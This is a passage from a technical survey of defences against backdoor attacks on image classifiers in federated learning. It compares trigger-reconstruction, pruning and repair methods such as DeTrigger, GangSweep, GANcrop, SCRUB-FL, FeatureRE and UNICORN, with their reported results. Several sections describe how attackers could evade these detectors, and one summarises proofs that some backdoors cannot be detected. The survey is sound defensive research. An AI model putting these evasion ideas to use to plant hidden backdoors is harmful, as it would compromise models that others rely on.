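| Bars, left | 14.58 | 98.00 | 12.28 |
| Bars, right | 13.09 | 98.15 | 8.13 |
| X in the centre | 12.38 | 99.37 | 6.67 |

The three patterns that do not form a solid block have the largest errors. Their size may explain part of the difference, because a pattern with more coloured pixels can accumulate more error. Gaps between the parts also raise a pattern's total variation, which makes the first test less likely to identify it as a backdoor. Four separate bars of 1 × 4 pixels have a total variation of 40, compared with 16 for a square with the same number of pixels. Even so, DeTrigger reduced the success of all eight attacks by at least 98%.

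A larger trigger error did not mean a weaker defence in this experiment. The X had almost twice the error of the red square and the largest fall in attack success. The results for different datasets and networks also suggest this.

| Dataset and network | Fall in attack success (%) | Fall in clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 87.65 | 10.13 |
| CIFAR-100, small network | 98.91 | 5.18 |
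| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.76 | 3.87 |
| STL-10, ResNet-18 | 97.60 | 2.14 |

On STL-10 the recovered trigger had no clear shape, and its error was the highest of the four datasets, even per pixel. Lee and colleagues suggest that large images and complex models together make triggers harder to extract. Yet attack success fell by the second-largest amount on STL-10. The fall was about ten points smaller on CIFAR-10, although the trigger recovered there with the same network architecture was more accurate. Neural Cleanse also recovered triggers that worked without resembling the originals.

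The two tables give different results for CIFAR-10. With the small network, attack success falls by 87.65% in the second table but by at least 98% for every trigger in the first. Lee and colleagues do not explain the gap, which could reflect a difference in the set-up or chance variation between runs. The 98.9% they highlight in their summary is the best of the four results in the second table.

### Removing the backdoor and keeping the client

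Most defences that identify a malicious client exclude its model from the average. Lee and colleagues tested what the averaged model loses when the excluded client also has useful data. They divided handwritten digits among ten clients so that the five malicious ones held most of the examples of 7, 8 and 9. They compared plain averaging with the Oracle, an ideal server that correctly identifies every malicious client and discards its model.

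| Server | Attack success | Accuracy on 7, 8 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 50.25% | 90.07% |
| Oracle, which discards all malicious models | 2.02% | 37.53% |

The Oracle makes no detection errors, so the whole loss comes from discarding what it detects. The paper's wording leaves some doubt about whether 37.53% is the remaining accuracy or the size of the drop. If it is the drop, about 53% would remain. Either way, the global model loses much of its ability to recognise three digits.

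The experiment assumes that attackers hold rare data and train on it properly. This is plausible if an attacker has taken over ordinary users' phones. But an attacker who registers fake clients may have no useful data to contribute, in which case the server would lose nothing by discarding those clients' models.

DeTrigger instead prunes the flagged models. Gu and colleagues had observed that triggers activate parts of a network that clean images mostly do not. The server therefore runs the confirmed trigger through each flagged model, calculates the gradient for each weight, and sets the weights with the largest gradients to zero, because they contribute most to the backdoor. It then averages the pruned models with the others.

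This makes a false positive less harmful, because an honest client still contributes most of what it learned if the server wrongly prunes its model. Lee and colleagues plotted models' internal representations of the road-sign images for five of the 43 labels. In a backdoored model, images with the trigger formed a separate cluster, and after pruning they moved back towards the ordinary images. In an honest client's model, the clusters stayed intact after unnecessary pruning. They conclude that pruning an honest client's model does little damage, but a plot of five labels cannot show a moderate loss of accuracy.

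Pruning should also help when honest clients have inherited a backdoor from the previous global model. A confirmed trigger may then flag every client, and excluding them all would leave the server with no models to average. DeTrigger can instead prune all the models, though this does some damage to each.

In the test with eight triggers, clean accuracy fell by 9% on average, though Lee and colleagues still describe the global model as highly accurate. In their overall comparison with other defences, however, DeTrigger's global model had higher clean accuracy than the Oracle's on both CIFAR-10 and the road signs. They attribute this to the useful knowledge in the pruned models. Later training could reconcile the two results by repairing some of the damage, but this explanation is untested. The Oracle still suppressed the attack better on CIFAR-10.

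In that comparison, the median and FLTrust reduced the attack slightly on the road signs and lowered clean accuracy. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean resisted the attack better but were less accurate than DeTrigger. The small network classified CIFAR-10 images poorly, with no method much above 55% clean accuracy, so these results are limited evidence of how DeTrigger would affect a model in practical use.

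### Attacks beyond the experiments

Lee and colleagues limit their claims to patches pasted over part of an image. A trigger that blends into the whole picture would not produce the compact gradient map that the first test checks for. They also assume that fewer than half the clients are malicious. The two tests do not obviously require this assumption, since whether a model's trigger works does not depend on what the other clients submit. The timing and rare-digit experiments both had equal numbers of malicious and honest clients.

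The DeTrigger paper discusses attackers who know about the defence but reports no experiments with them. Such attackers could all use a trigger with a high total variation, such as scattered pixels, and the first test may then not mark any of them. If it marks none, the second test has no confirmed trigger to try on the other models, and the whole defence fails. The paper suggests that the server could raise the threshold or look for other kinds of pattern, and argues that this is acceptable because pruning does little harm to accuracy. However, a higher threshold would put more honest clients under suspicion, and the second test would have to clear them all.

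An attacker could also try to hide the trigger from the gradients, which describe the effect of very small changes to a clean image. Suppose a malicious client trains its model to respond only if at least 12 of the trigger's 16 pixels are present. Slightly brightening any one of them then has almost no effect, so the trigger may not appear in the averaged gradients. The repeated corrections might not help, because they start from the first gradients. Neural Cleanse also starts with gradients, but it takes many more steps and can change large parts of the image along the way, so it is more likely to reach the point where the backdoor responds. Ordinary training may produce a similar model even if the attacker doesn't intend it.

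The February 2025 revision has the same timings and trigger errors as the November 2024 original. A third version has since replaced it, according to *New research explores federated learning vulnerabilities and defenses against backdoor attacks*, a page on the news aggregator PulseAugur. The page lists Songkuk Kim as an additional author, and its summary repeats the 251-fold speedup.

The same page describes a new version of the work on DMBA, the attack that gives different malicious clients different triggers and target labels. PulseAugur reports that all the backdoors DMBA planted had success rates above 80%. DeTrigger has an advantage over FedGame against DMBA because it reconstructs triggers from each client model and can confirm several in the same round. But a trigger confirmed for one attacker may not work on another attacker's model, so the first test would have to catch each attacker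 separately.

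## GANcrop and SCRUB-FL: trigger generators used to repair models

DeTrigger repairs a flagged client model by deleting some of its weights. FederatedReverse instead keeps all the weights and retrains the model on correctly labelled images stamped with the reconstructed trigger. This retraining can fail if the model responds to the attacker's trigger in a way that the reconstructed trigger does not cover. Several defences therefore train a generator, a small neural network that can produce many triggers for the same model.

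### Why one trigger may not be enough

In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) planted a 3 × 3 pixel trigger in a CIFAR-10 classifier and then searched for it repeatedly from different random starting points. The searches returned different patterns, many of which worked better than the original. Training on one trigger had made the model respond to a range of triggers. A model trained on a checkerboard trigger, for example, also responded to the inverted checkerboard and to some patterns in between.

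A search for a single mask and pattern finds one point in this range, which may be far from the attacker's trigger. The generator instead turns random numbers z into a pattern G(z), so new random numbers give a new trigger. Image generators normally learn from examples, but a defender has no examples of the triggers. It can only stamp a pattern on clean images and read off F, the probability that the model assigns to the target label. Qiao and colleagues therefore train the generator to minimise

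max(0, β − F(G(z))) − αI

The first term penalises triggers whose probability is below a threshold β. If β is 0.8, a trigger with a probability of 0.6 adds 0.2 to the loss, while triggers at 0.8 and 0.95 add nothing. I is an estimate of how varied the generator's output is, so subtracting it rewards variety. With α = 0, the generator produced only a few patterns, and with α = 10, many of its patterns no longer worked. The experiments mostly used α = 0.1.

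For the repair, they stamped newly generated triggers on 1% of the training images, kept the correct labels and trained the model for ten more passes. They tested 51 black-and-white triggers, which represent all 512 possible ones if rotations, reflections and inversions count as the same pattern. The repair reduced attack success from between 92.3% and 99.8% to between 1.2% and 5.9%. After repairs with a single reconstructed trigger, attack success ranged from 2.4% to 51.4%. With the generator, it averaged 3.4%, close to the 2.4% they achieved by training on the attacker's own trigger.

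These results depend on assumptions that favour the defender, who had 8,000 clean images and knew the size of the trigger. Because the size was known, the generator had to produce only 27 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, compared with 4,096 for Neural Cleanse.

### GangSweep

The generator in *GangSweep* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2020) does not need to know the trigger's size. It takes an image x and returns a change G(x) to add to it. The defender trains one generator for each possible target label t, with the loss

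‖G(x)‖₂ + α max(0, maxᵢ≠ₜ fᵢ − fₜ)

Here fᵢ is the probability that the suspect model assigns to label i for the changed image. The first term keeps the change small, and the second is zero once t is the most likely label. The name refers to generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to fool a second network that trains alongside it. In GangSweep, the suspect model replaces the second network, and its weights stay fixed.

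The generator tends to return a different change for each image when the label is clean, but for a backdoored label it returns much the same change every time, and this change resembles the trigger. GangSweep therefore tests whether a change computed for one image also works on other images of the same class. If it works more than 90% of the time, GangSweep uses an anomaly index based on the model's raw scores to decide whether the label is infected.

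When Zhu and colleagues planted triggers in both bottom corners of the images, GangSweep recovered both, while Neural Cleanse recovered only one. The researchers repaired models by training them on correctly labeled images stamped with the recovered triggers. On CIFAR-10, this reduced attack success from 99.0% to 0.44% with GangSweep and to 7.8% with Neural Cleanse. When the attacker also flipped images horizontally at random, attack success after the repair was 0.6% with GangSweep and 74.9% with Neural Cleanse.

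Clean accuracy rose from 82.5% to 91.4% after GangSweep's repair, although a model that never had a backdoor scored only 83.5%. Either the original models had not finished training or the repair used some of the test images.

GangSweep took 913 seconds to check one CIFAR-10 model on a laptop graphics card, compared with 653 for Neural Cleanse. On that hardware, GangSweep would take about ten hours per round to check 40 client models.

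### GANcrop: flag first, then repair

Gan, Gan and colleagues (2024) warn in *GANcrop* that applying GangSweep directly to federated learning may prevent the global model from converging. Their server first flags the client models that look malicious, then trains generators only against those.

The detector works on the models' weights, so it needs examples of honest and malicious models to learn from. The server creates these by simulating federated training on a public dataset, with some of the simulated clients stamping triggers away from the centre of their images. It then uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar representations to two models of the same kind and different ones to an honest and a malicious model. The loss is

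−log(exp(s / τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ / τ))

where s is the similarity between two models of the same kind, each sₖ is the similarity between an honest and a malicious model, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences. Gan and colleagues call s and sₖ distances, but minimising the loss would then push models of the same kind apart. A classifier trained on the representations decides which client models to flag.

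The detector may miss attacks that differ from the simulated ones, such as those that put the trigger in the middle of the image. The experiments used only one attack method, so they don't show how well the detector works against others.

For each flagged model, the server trains a GangSweep-style generator, adds the resulting triggers to correctly labeled clean images, and retrains the model on these images. It then averages the repaired models with the unflagged ones.

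The experiments trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 50 rounds, with the data divided among 40 clients using a Dirichlet parameter of 0.7. Twelve clients (30%) were malicious and attacked in every round. Gan and colleagues counted a round as successfully defended if the backdoor worked less than 30% of the time, a lenient standard. Krum, the trimmed mean and plain averaging had almost no effect on the attack. GangSweep without prior flagging defended well but had the lowest clean accuracy of the six methods. GANcrop had the second lowest, and Gan and colleagues present it as a compromise between accuracy and protection.

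A round, including the clients' training, took 477 seconds with GANcrop, 451 with GangSweep and 258 with plain averaging. Flagging therefore saved no time overall, even though it reduces the number of models that need a generator. GangSweep added 193 seconds, less than five seconds per client and far below the 913 seconds Zhu and colleagues needed for one model. Faster hardware is unlikely to explain all the difference. Gan and colleagues probably used a much shorter search, but they do not say how they adapted GangSweep.

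### What a wrongly flagged client loses

Suppose GANcrop's detector flags ten of the twelve malicious clients and three of the 28 honest ones. A server that excludes flagged clients would average the remaining 27 models and lose what the three flagged honest clients had learned in that round. The two malicious clients it missed would have 7.4% of the weight. A server that repairs the flagged models can average all 40, so the three honest clients still contribute and the two missed attackers have 5% of the weight. However, this approach depends on the repair having worked on the ten flagged malicious models.

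Repair can still harm an honest client's model, because retraining pulls it towards the server's clean data and may overwrite what it learned from unusual examples. The comparison with GangSweep gives a rough idea of this harm. A server that repairs every model without flagging any first treats all 28 honest clients as false positives, which is the most likely reason for GangSweep's low accuracy.

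Gan and colleagues also tested the unflagged and repaired models separately. They found lower clean accuracy in the repaired models, which they suggest may be due to the repair data. But the backdoor worked much more often in the unflagged models. Either the detector missed some attackers or honest clients inherited the backdoor from the previous global model. In both cases, a server that excluded every flagged client would have kept only the models in which the backdoor worked more often.

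### Repairing the global model

If the server repairs only the global model, it doesn't have to flag any clients. One option is to train in reverse, as in BaEraser, which Liu, Fan and colleagues (2022) describe in *Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning*. It reconstructs triggers with the generators of Qiao and colleagues and then minimises

a(ℓ_clean − ℓ_trigger) + b Σₖ ωₖ|θₖ − θₖ⁰|

Here ℓ_clean is the loss on clean images with their correct labels, and ℓ_trigger is the loss on stamped images with the attacker's label. The minus sign makes the model worse at predicting that label. Since ℓ_trigger can grow without limit, the last term keeps each weight θₖ close to its original value θₖ⁰, especially if the weight matters for clean images (a large ωₖ). BaEraser was not designed for federated learning. It reduced attack success by about 98% on average, while accuracy fell by less than five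 points.

In *FLSAD*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) apply the same kind of generator to federated learning. They do not specify who runs it, but the server is the natural choice because the search needs only the backdoored model and some validation images. They criticise other defences for assuming clean samples, although their own search and repair also appear to need them.

FLSAD repairs the model using attention maps, which show where in an image a layer responds most strongly. Its loss is the usual classification loss plus the distance between the maps of earlier and later layers. The repair is based on the idea that the backdoor sits mostly in the later layers. If these focus on a Post-it note stuck to a stop sign while the earlier layers respond to the whole sign, the repair draws the later layers' focus back to the sign. This may work less well if the trigger also stands out in the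 earlier layers, as a bright square probably would.

With 30 malicious clients out of 100, FLSAD reduced attack success on CIFAR-10 from 54–61% to about 1% or less. Clean accuracy rose by three to seven points, so the additional training again seems to have improved the model overall. When Chen and colleagues ran the repair without reconstructed triggers, one attack on handwritten digits still succeeded 40.53% of the time, compared with 1.87% for the full method. This is good evidence that the triggers contribute to the repair beyond what retraining alone achieves.

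### SCRUB-FL: the clients train the generators

*SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) has the clients look for poisoned images in their own data. A malicious client's data contains the actual trigger, so a generator trained on it could learn the trigger without searching a model. This differs from the usual trigger reconstruction, and the generator produces whole images instead of a mask and pattern.

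In each round, a client trains its model as usual and then runs two tests on the images of each label. The first test finds the direction in which the model's internal representations of the images vary most, and flags images that lie more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in that direction. The second splits the representations into two clusters and flags the images in the smaller one. The client trains a GAN on all the flagged images and sends the GAN's generator to the server along with its model.

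The server averages the generators' weights but does not use the result until training has finished. It then generates 1,000 images and trains the global model for ten passes to minimise

3ℓ_forget + ℓ_preserve

The first term is lowest when the model assigns the same probability to every label for a generated image. With ten labels, ℓ_forget is then ln 10, or about 2.3, compared with 6.2 when the model assigns 99.1% to one label and 0.1% to each of the others. The second term is the ordinary loss on the server's 500 clean images with their correct labels.

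Wehbi and colleagues tested SCRUB-FL on non-IID data with 100 clients, 20 of them selected per round. Between 20% and 40% of the clients were malicious. The attacks used one trigger with one target label, several triggers with different targets, or several triggers that work only together. The table shows average attack success followed by clean accuracy, both in percent. FLAME limits the size of updates and adds noise to them, and Fine-Pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images before retraining the model.

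| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Road signs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.39 / 81.67 | 99.08 / 96.18 |
| FLAME | 67.94 / 56.96 | 47.22 / 65.21 |
| FLTrust | 68.43 / 65.16 | 54.78 / 70.87 |
| Fine-Pruning | 8.67 / 72.65 | 9.78 / 42.43 |
| Neural Cleanse | 12.70 / 66.98 | 8.62 / 37.26 |
| SCRUB-FL | 4.04 / 77.88 | 3.88 / 91.23 |

The abstract gives 3.88% as the lowest attack success rate, but it is the average for road signs. The lowest rate in a single CIFAR-10 experiment was 3.44%. The baselines may also have been poorly tuned. Repair with Neural Cleanse lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost 15 points in this paper's tests, whereas the repaired model in Zhu and colleagues' tests had a clean accuracy of 91.1%.

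It is unclear how much the generated triggers contribute to the repair. The clustering test flags images for every label even if a client's data is clean, so honest clients train their generators on ordinary images. Most of the averaged generators come from these clients, and Wehbi and colleagues do not measure whether the resulting images activate the backdoor. When they left out either of the two tests for poisoned images, attack success still stayed below 10%. Repairing the model with random images instead of generated ones would have been more informative.

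A low attack success rate also doesn't mean that the model classifies images with the trigger correctly. SCRUB-FL trains the model to be undecided about generated images, so it may no longer classify a stop sign with a Post-it as a speed-limit sign but could still mistake it for some other sign. GANcrop trains the model to give the correct label by using correctly labelled images stamped with a trigger.

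SCRUB-FL assumes that malicious clients poison only their data and train their generators as instructed. An attacker who controls the client's software could instead send a useless generator or one with weights large enough to dominate the average. FederatedReverse has the same weakness. The global model also keeps its backdoor until training ends, which matters if people use it before then. However, the server needs only the averages of the models and generators, so the design could in principle work with secure aggregation.

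A server can also generate triggers without clean images or help from clients. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Protect Federated Learning Against Backdoor Attacks via Data-Free Trigger Generation*, train a generator to produce images that the newly averaged model classifies confidently but the previous global model classifies with little confidence. These images reflect what the model has just learned, which may include a trigger. The server overlays patterns from them on other generated images, keeps the patterns that change the predictions, and drops every client model that clearly responds to one. Because it drops these models rather than repairing them, it doesn't need the clean images that the repairs above use to preserve accuracy. The method assumes that the previous global model was clean, since a backdoor that both models share would not show up as a difference.

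## FeatureRE and triggers that are not small patches

The searches described so far mostly look for a mask and a pattern, meaning a small region that has the same colours in every image. Attackers can also use other kinds of trigger. A colour filter changes every pixel, a slight warping changes each image differently, and a model can even learn to respond to something that was already in the scene. Several newer methods therefore look for backdoors in the model's internal features, where very different triggers may have similar effects.

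### What a mask and a pattern can describe

Neural Cleanse writes the stamped image as x′ = (1 − m)x + mp and searches for the smallest mask m that makes the model predict a given label. Suppose the trigger darkens the whole image by 20%. The formula can describe this with a black pattern and a mask of 0.2 at every pixel, but on a 32 × 32 image that mask has a size of 205. In the earlier example of a model with ten labels, the median mask size was 93. The inequality δ(t) ≤ |T| still holds, but because |T| is now above the median, it no longer ensures that the target label's mask is unusually small.

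A filter that increases contrast does not fit the formula. Suppose it changes a pixel value of 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.8 to 0.9. Two images that differed by 0.6 at that pixel now differ by 0.8, but the formula multiplies such differences by 1 − m, so it can never increase them. Warping also breaks the assumption of a fixed pattern, because each pixel's new colour comes from its neighbours and so depends on the picture. Some attacks use a separate network to produce a new trigger for every image.

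Backdoors triggered by natural features violate a more basic assumption, that the trigger can be added to any image. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a model to label green cars as birds. Its backdoor responds only to cars, so a server with few pictures of cars could hardly test for it. None of the experiments below includes such a trigger, so they do not measure its effect on these searches.

A mask search can sometimes work even when the trigger is large. In *UNICORN*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) measured how often the triggers recovered by Neural Cleanse worked on new images. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who wrote *Neural Cleanse*.) The rate was 92% for a patch and about 90% for two fixed patterns that covered the whole image. It fell to between 64% and 74% for colour filters, 62% for warping and 56% for a trigger that reduces the number of colours. How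 much of the image a trigger covers seems to matter less than whether it changes each image differently.

### The observation behind FeatureRE

A backdoor that works on any image has to override whatever else the image shows. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), looked for signs of this inside the model. They split the network at its last convolutional layer. The first part, A, turns an image x into a list of features a = A(x), and the second part, B, turns the features into a label.

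The FeatureRE paper examines CIFAR-10 models with six kinds of backdoor, including patches, filters, warping and triggers that differ for each image. In each model, it identifies the 3% of features that mattered most to the backdoor. These features had similar values for most images with the trigger, whatever the images showed, while the other features still varied.

If a network had only three features and the backdoor always set the third to 5, all images with the trigger would lie on a flat plane at height 5. Wang, Mei and colleagues call the general case a hyperplane and write it as ma = mp, where the mask m selects the features and p holds their values. (Strictly speaking, a hyperplane fixes one feature, and fixing more gives a flat set with fewer dimensions.)

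### How FeatureRE searches

FeatureRE trains a small network F that takes a clean image and returns one with the trigger. At the same time it looks for the mask m that minimises

ℓ(t, B((1 − m)a + mp))

where t is the target label, a comes from a clean image, and p is the average of A(F(x)) over the clean images. This is the Neural Cleanse formula with features in place of pixels. The search takes the features of an ordinary image, overwrites those under the mask and checks whether the second half of the network now predicts t.

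Three constraints prevent trivial solutions:

- **Similar images.** F(x) must stay close to x, with a mean squared difference of at most 0.15 on normalised pixel values. Otherwise F could simply paint a bird over every image.
- **Constant features.** The features under the mask must be almost the same for all images with the trigger, with a standard deviation of at most 0.25.
- **A small mask.** The mask may cover at most 5% of the features. A larger one could copy most of what makes a picture of a bird look like a bird to the model.

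The program makes up to 400 passes. In each pass, it adjusts F and then m, and adds a penalty for any constraint the current solution violates. It reports a backdoor if overwriting the features moves more than 80% of the images to the target label. Clean models can have natural shortcuts that pass this test, so FeatureRE uses another published method to distinguish these shortcuts from planted backdoors.

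The 80% threshold does not depend on the model's other labels, whereas the anomaly index works only if most of them are clean. In one experiment, the trigger made the model assign images of each label to the next label in the list, so all ten labels were targets. FeatureRE classified 18 of 20 models correctly.

### Detection and repair results

The table combines results from the two papers. It shows how many of 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 models each method found, and how many of 20 clean ones it flagged. The papers used different colour filters, so the entries in the colour-filter row are not exactly comparable.

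| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | FeatureRE | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 19 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Colour filter | 2 | 5 | 18 | 20 |
| Warping | 8 | 3 | 18 | 18 |
| Different for each image | not tested | 3 | 19 | not tested |
| Clean models flagged | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

TABOR flagged three of the 20 clean models and three of the models with warping or per-image triggers, so it detected those triggers no better than guessing would.

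FeatureRE's average detection accuracy was 93%. The abstract gives this figure alongside a mention of four datasets and seven attacks, but the average covers only three datasets and four attacks. Smaller tests of other attacks gave accuracies between 85% and 95%. The lowest was for an attack that poisons images without changing their labels. Wang, Mei and colleagues suspect that this attack mixes the backdoor's features with ordinary ones.

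To repair a model, FeatureRE flips the sign of the features under the mask, without retraining. This reduced attack success from 96.76% to 0.26% on average for filters, warping and per-image triggers, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points. The mask has to cover enough of the backdoor's features for the repair to work. When it could cover only 1% of all features, the warping attack still succeeded 57.75% of the time.

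An attacker who knows about FeatureRE can train the model so that the backdoor's features do not separate cleanly from the rest. This lowered detection accuracy from 98% to 65%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 94.3% to 87.4% and the attack's success rate from almost 100% to 93.7%. Malicious clients in federated learning control their own training, so they could try the same thing. A server could easily miss the seven-point drop in clean accuracy, since accuracy also varies between honest clients.

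### UNICORN: searching for the right representation

UNICORN keeps the idea of a mask and a pattern but applies them after translating the image into another representation:

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m)φ(x) + mp)

Here φ translates the image into another representation and φ⁻¹ translates it back. With no translation, this is the ordinary Neural Cleanse formula. A colour filter changes every pixel, but in a suitable representation it may change only a few numbers, in which case a small mask can describe it.

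The server does not need to know which representation the attacker used. During the search, UNICORN trains one network for φ and another for its inverse, and applying φ and then its inverse to an image must return nearly the same image. The mask may cover at most 10% of the new representation, and the image with the trigger must look similar to the original. Following FeatureRE, UNICORN also requires that the features the trigger sets lead to the target label even when the remaining features come from other images.

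The recovered triggers worked on 95.60% of test images on average, across eight attacks and nine network architectures on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Without the requirement on the features, the average on one architecture fell from 94.25% to 64.56%. But adding that requirement to Neural Cleanse raised its accuracy on filter backdoors only from 52.5% to 55%, so the change of representation is also necessary.

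FeatureRE and UNICORN used ten clean images per label, and FeatureRE's accuracy dropped sharply with fewer. FeatureRE took almost nine minutes to check a CIFAR-10 model, and UNICORN took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse.

### Searching the activations directly

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CEPA*, search a model's activations without training any extra networks. For each clean image x, their method looks for a separate small change δₓ, and it minimises the average of

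−log p_t(x + δₓ) + λ‖f(x + δₓ) − f(x) − μ‖²

The first term is small when the model predicts the target label t. In the second, f(x) is the activations of an inner layer, and μ is the average change in these activations over all images. The pixel changes may therefore differ from image to image, as they do with warping, provided they affect the activations similarly.

The changes that fool the model should have little in common internally when the label is clean. Li and colleagues expect a backdoored label to produce a large μ with little variation around it, so they calculate one anomaly index for the length of μ and another for the variation relative to that length.

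Li and colleagues tested one clean CIFAR-10 model and one backdoored by each of four attacks (a patch, warping, a blended picture and a faint chessboard). At the fifth layer, the target label's indices were between 2.25 and 27.5 in the backdoored models, and the clean model's indices were at most 0.5. At the thirteenth layer, the method missed the chessboard, and the clean model had an index of 2.02. They suggest searching several layers and reporting a backdoor if any index reaches 2, but this rule would have flagged their clean model because of its index at the thirteenth layer.

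The method used ten clean images per label and took about two hours per model, whereas training the model took 20 minutes. *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025), a workshop paper with a nearly identical abstract, appears to be the published version. It reports that the method compares favourably with a range of other defences.

Ordinary features can also mislead such a search, since adding the features of a bird makes even a model without a backdoor predict "bird". *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) describes a way to identify these features first. For each label, the method learns a mask over the features that lets the classifier recognise the label from the selected features but not from the rest. This again requires clean images of every label.

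### Client models that are still training

These experiments all used single models that had finished training. The closest test in federated learning is in FedGame, which applied FeatureRE to the averaged model, but the triggers were patches, and Neural Cleanse worked about as well on them. Nobody appears to have tested FeatureRE, UNICORN or CEPA on individual client models during federated training.

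FeatureRE may work less well on client models. Wang, Mei and colleagues argue that a successful backdoor has to keep its features separate from ordinary ones, because mixing them would lower either clean accuracy or attack success. But a client model from an early round may have low clean accuracy anyway, and a weakly poisoned one may have low attack success, so their argument doesn't show that the features would be separate in either case.

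Non-IID data could also cause false positives, as with Neural Cleanse. If an honest client's model already labels 60% of images as birds, overwriting a few features may raise that share above FeatureRE's 80% threshold. The server would then depend on the additional test for natural shortcuts, which Wang, Mei and colleagues used only on models trained in the ordinary way.

### Triggers split among clients

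Splitting a patch among several clients leaves each piece small and fixed, so a mask can still describe it. But it breaks the assumption that each target label has one trigger. Lian and colleagues tested every combination of the four pieces on 60 models trained this way, and none of the models needed all four. In 19 of them, a single piece had a success rate of at least 80%.

Splitting the trigger should make the mask smaller when the server searches a single client model. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the complete trigger had 24 pixels and each piece had six, so a mask of only six pixels may work on the model of a client that trained on one piece. But the masks from different malicious clients would show different pieces, so a server that looked for matching masks would not connect them. Comparing the target labels would work better.

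The server may also rarely receive updates trained on two different pieces in the same round. Lian and colleagues had four malicious clients among 100 and mostly selected ten at random per round, so only about 5% of such rounds would include two or more of the four. The global model still accumulates responses to all the pieces, and honest clients start training from it, so a piece recovered from one client's model may also work on theirs. These effects on client models are predictions, since Lian and colleagues ran their searches only on the global model.

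A search of the global model can find several different triggers for the same label but returns only one candidate. This matters for the Neural Cleanse repairs that Lian and colleagues tested, which used 100 clean images. The table shows attack success with the complete trigger before and after the repair, and with the best single piece after it.

| Network and position of the pieces | Trained on the complete trigger | Trained on pieces | Best piece after repair (trained on pieces) |
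|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, close together | 87.0% → 20.9% | 86.4% → 11.7% | 4.2% |
| VGG-11, close together | 81.1% → 27.7% | 75.4% → 19.0% | 23.3% |
| ResNet-18, in the corners | 85.7% → 35.4% | 92.7% → 58.4% | 11.2% |

The repair worked better on the split backdoor than on the ordinary one when the pieces were close together. It worked much worse when the pieces were in the corners, and Lian and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps the search settles on one or two corners, so the model never learns to ignore the others.

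The last row also shows that testing a single piece can be misleading. After the repair, the best piece worked only 11.2% of the time, but all four together still worked 58.4% of the time. The search results did not indicate this problem either, since the reconstructed trigger had reached a 99% success rate on every model before the repair.

### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Better searches cannot solve the problem completely. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under certain conditions, some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient algorithm.

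Their first result applies to any classifier, provided the tester can only submit inputs and read outputs. If secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can add a backdoor such that no efficient tester can find an input on which the altered and original models disagree. A federated server can also read the weights of the client models it receives, so this result does not rule out detection there.

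The second result holds even if the tester can see all the weights and the training data. But it covers only certain simple models, such as those built on random Fourier features, in which the first layer is random and training adjusts only the last one. It also assumes that a particular cryptographic problem is hard to solve. The proof does not extend to the deep convolutional networks in the experiments above.

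Gradient-based searches succeed in practice because common backdoors are less precise than those based on signatures. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoor detection, a backdoored model's output often changes slowly around inputs that carry the trigger. A search can therefore find an approximate trigger and improve it step by step. With a signature-based backdoor, an almost correct signature has no more effect than a random one, so the search has nothing to guide it.

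Both results also assume that the attacker controls the training of the entire model, whereas a malicious client controls only its own model. The proofs do not show that an undetectable backdoor would survive averaging.

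## What the server must see, hold and compute

To search for triggers, a server needs models to run, images to try patterns on and enough time between rounds. The defences described so far differ widely in how much of each they need. The table compares them for a round with ten clients and ten labels.

| Defence | Individual client models | Server clean data | Triggers | Target labels | Malicious clients | Searches at the server |
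|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse on every client model | Needed | Some images, possibly from another domain | Small fixed patches | Fewer than half of all labels | No limit by design | 100 |
| FederatedReverse | Not needed | None (clients use their own) | Small fixed patches | Fewer than half of all labels | Depends on how the server merges reports | None (up to 10 per client) |
| FedGame | Needed for scoring | About 500 to 5,000 images, possibly from another domain | Patches | One per round | Up to 80% in tests | 10 |
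| DeTrigger | Needed | 10 to 1,000 images covering all labels | Compact patches | Any number | Fewer than half | 100, all very short |
| GANcrop | Needed | A public dataset, plus labelled images for repair | Similar to those in its simulated attacks | One per generator | 30% in tests | At least one generator per flagged model |
| SCRUB-FL | Not needed | 500 labelled images | Any that clients can find in their own data | Several | Up to 40% in tests, poisoning only their data | None (clients train generators) |
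| FeatureRE on every client model | Needed | 10 images per label | Patches, filters and warping | Any number | No federated tests | 100 |

The number of searches in the last column doesn't predict running time well. DeTrigger and FeatureRE both need 100 searches, but DeTrigger processed 50 clients in under a second. FeatureRE takes almost nine minutes for one CIFAR-10 model, or about an hour and a half for ten clients on one graphics card.

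The content of the server's images matters more than their number. FedGame could use photographs of road signs to detect backdoors, instead of images of animals and vehicles like the clients'. Repair is more demanding because GANcrop and SCRUB-FL retrain models on correctly labelled images, and a road sign has no correct label in CIFAR-10. A server without images from the clients' domain may therefore be able to detect a backdoor but not remove it by retraining.

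In *Defending the Edge*, Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025) object that trigger reconstruction needs clean data, which may be unavailable where privacy matters. Their detector also uses 64 images at the server, though they report that images from a different distribution work too. FedGame can also use images from a different distribution, but the objection still applies to repair and to searches that need images of every label.

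The defences also differ in whether they need an honest majority. FedGame does not. But it recovers only one trigger per round, so two small groups of attackers with different target labels may be more dangerous to it than one large group.

### Secure aggregation

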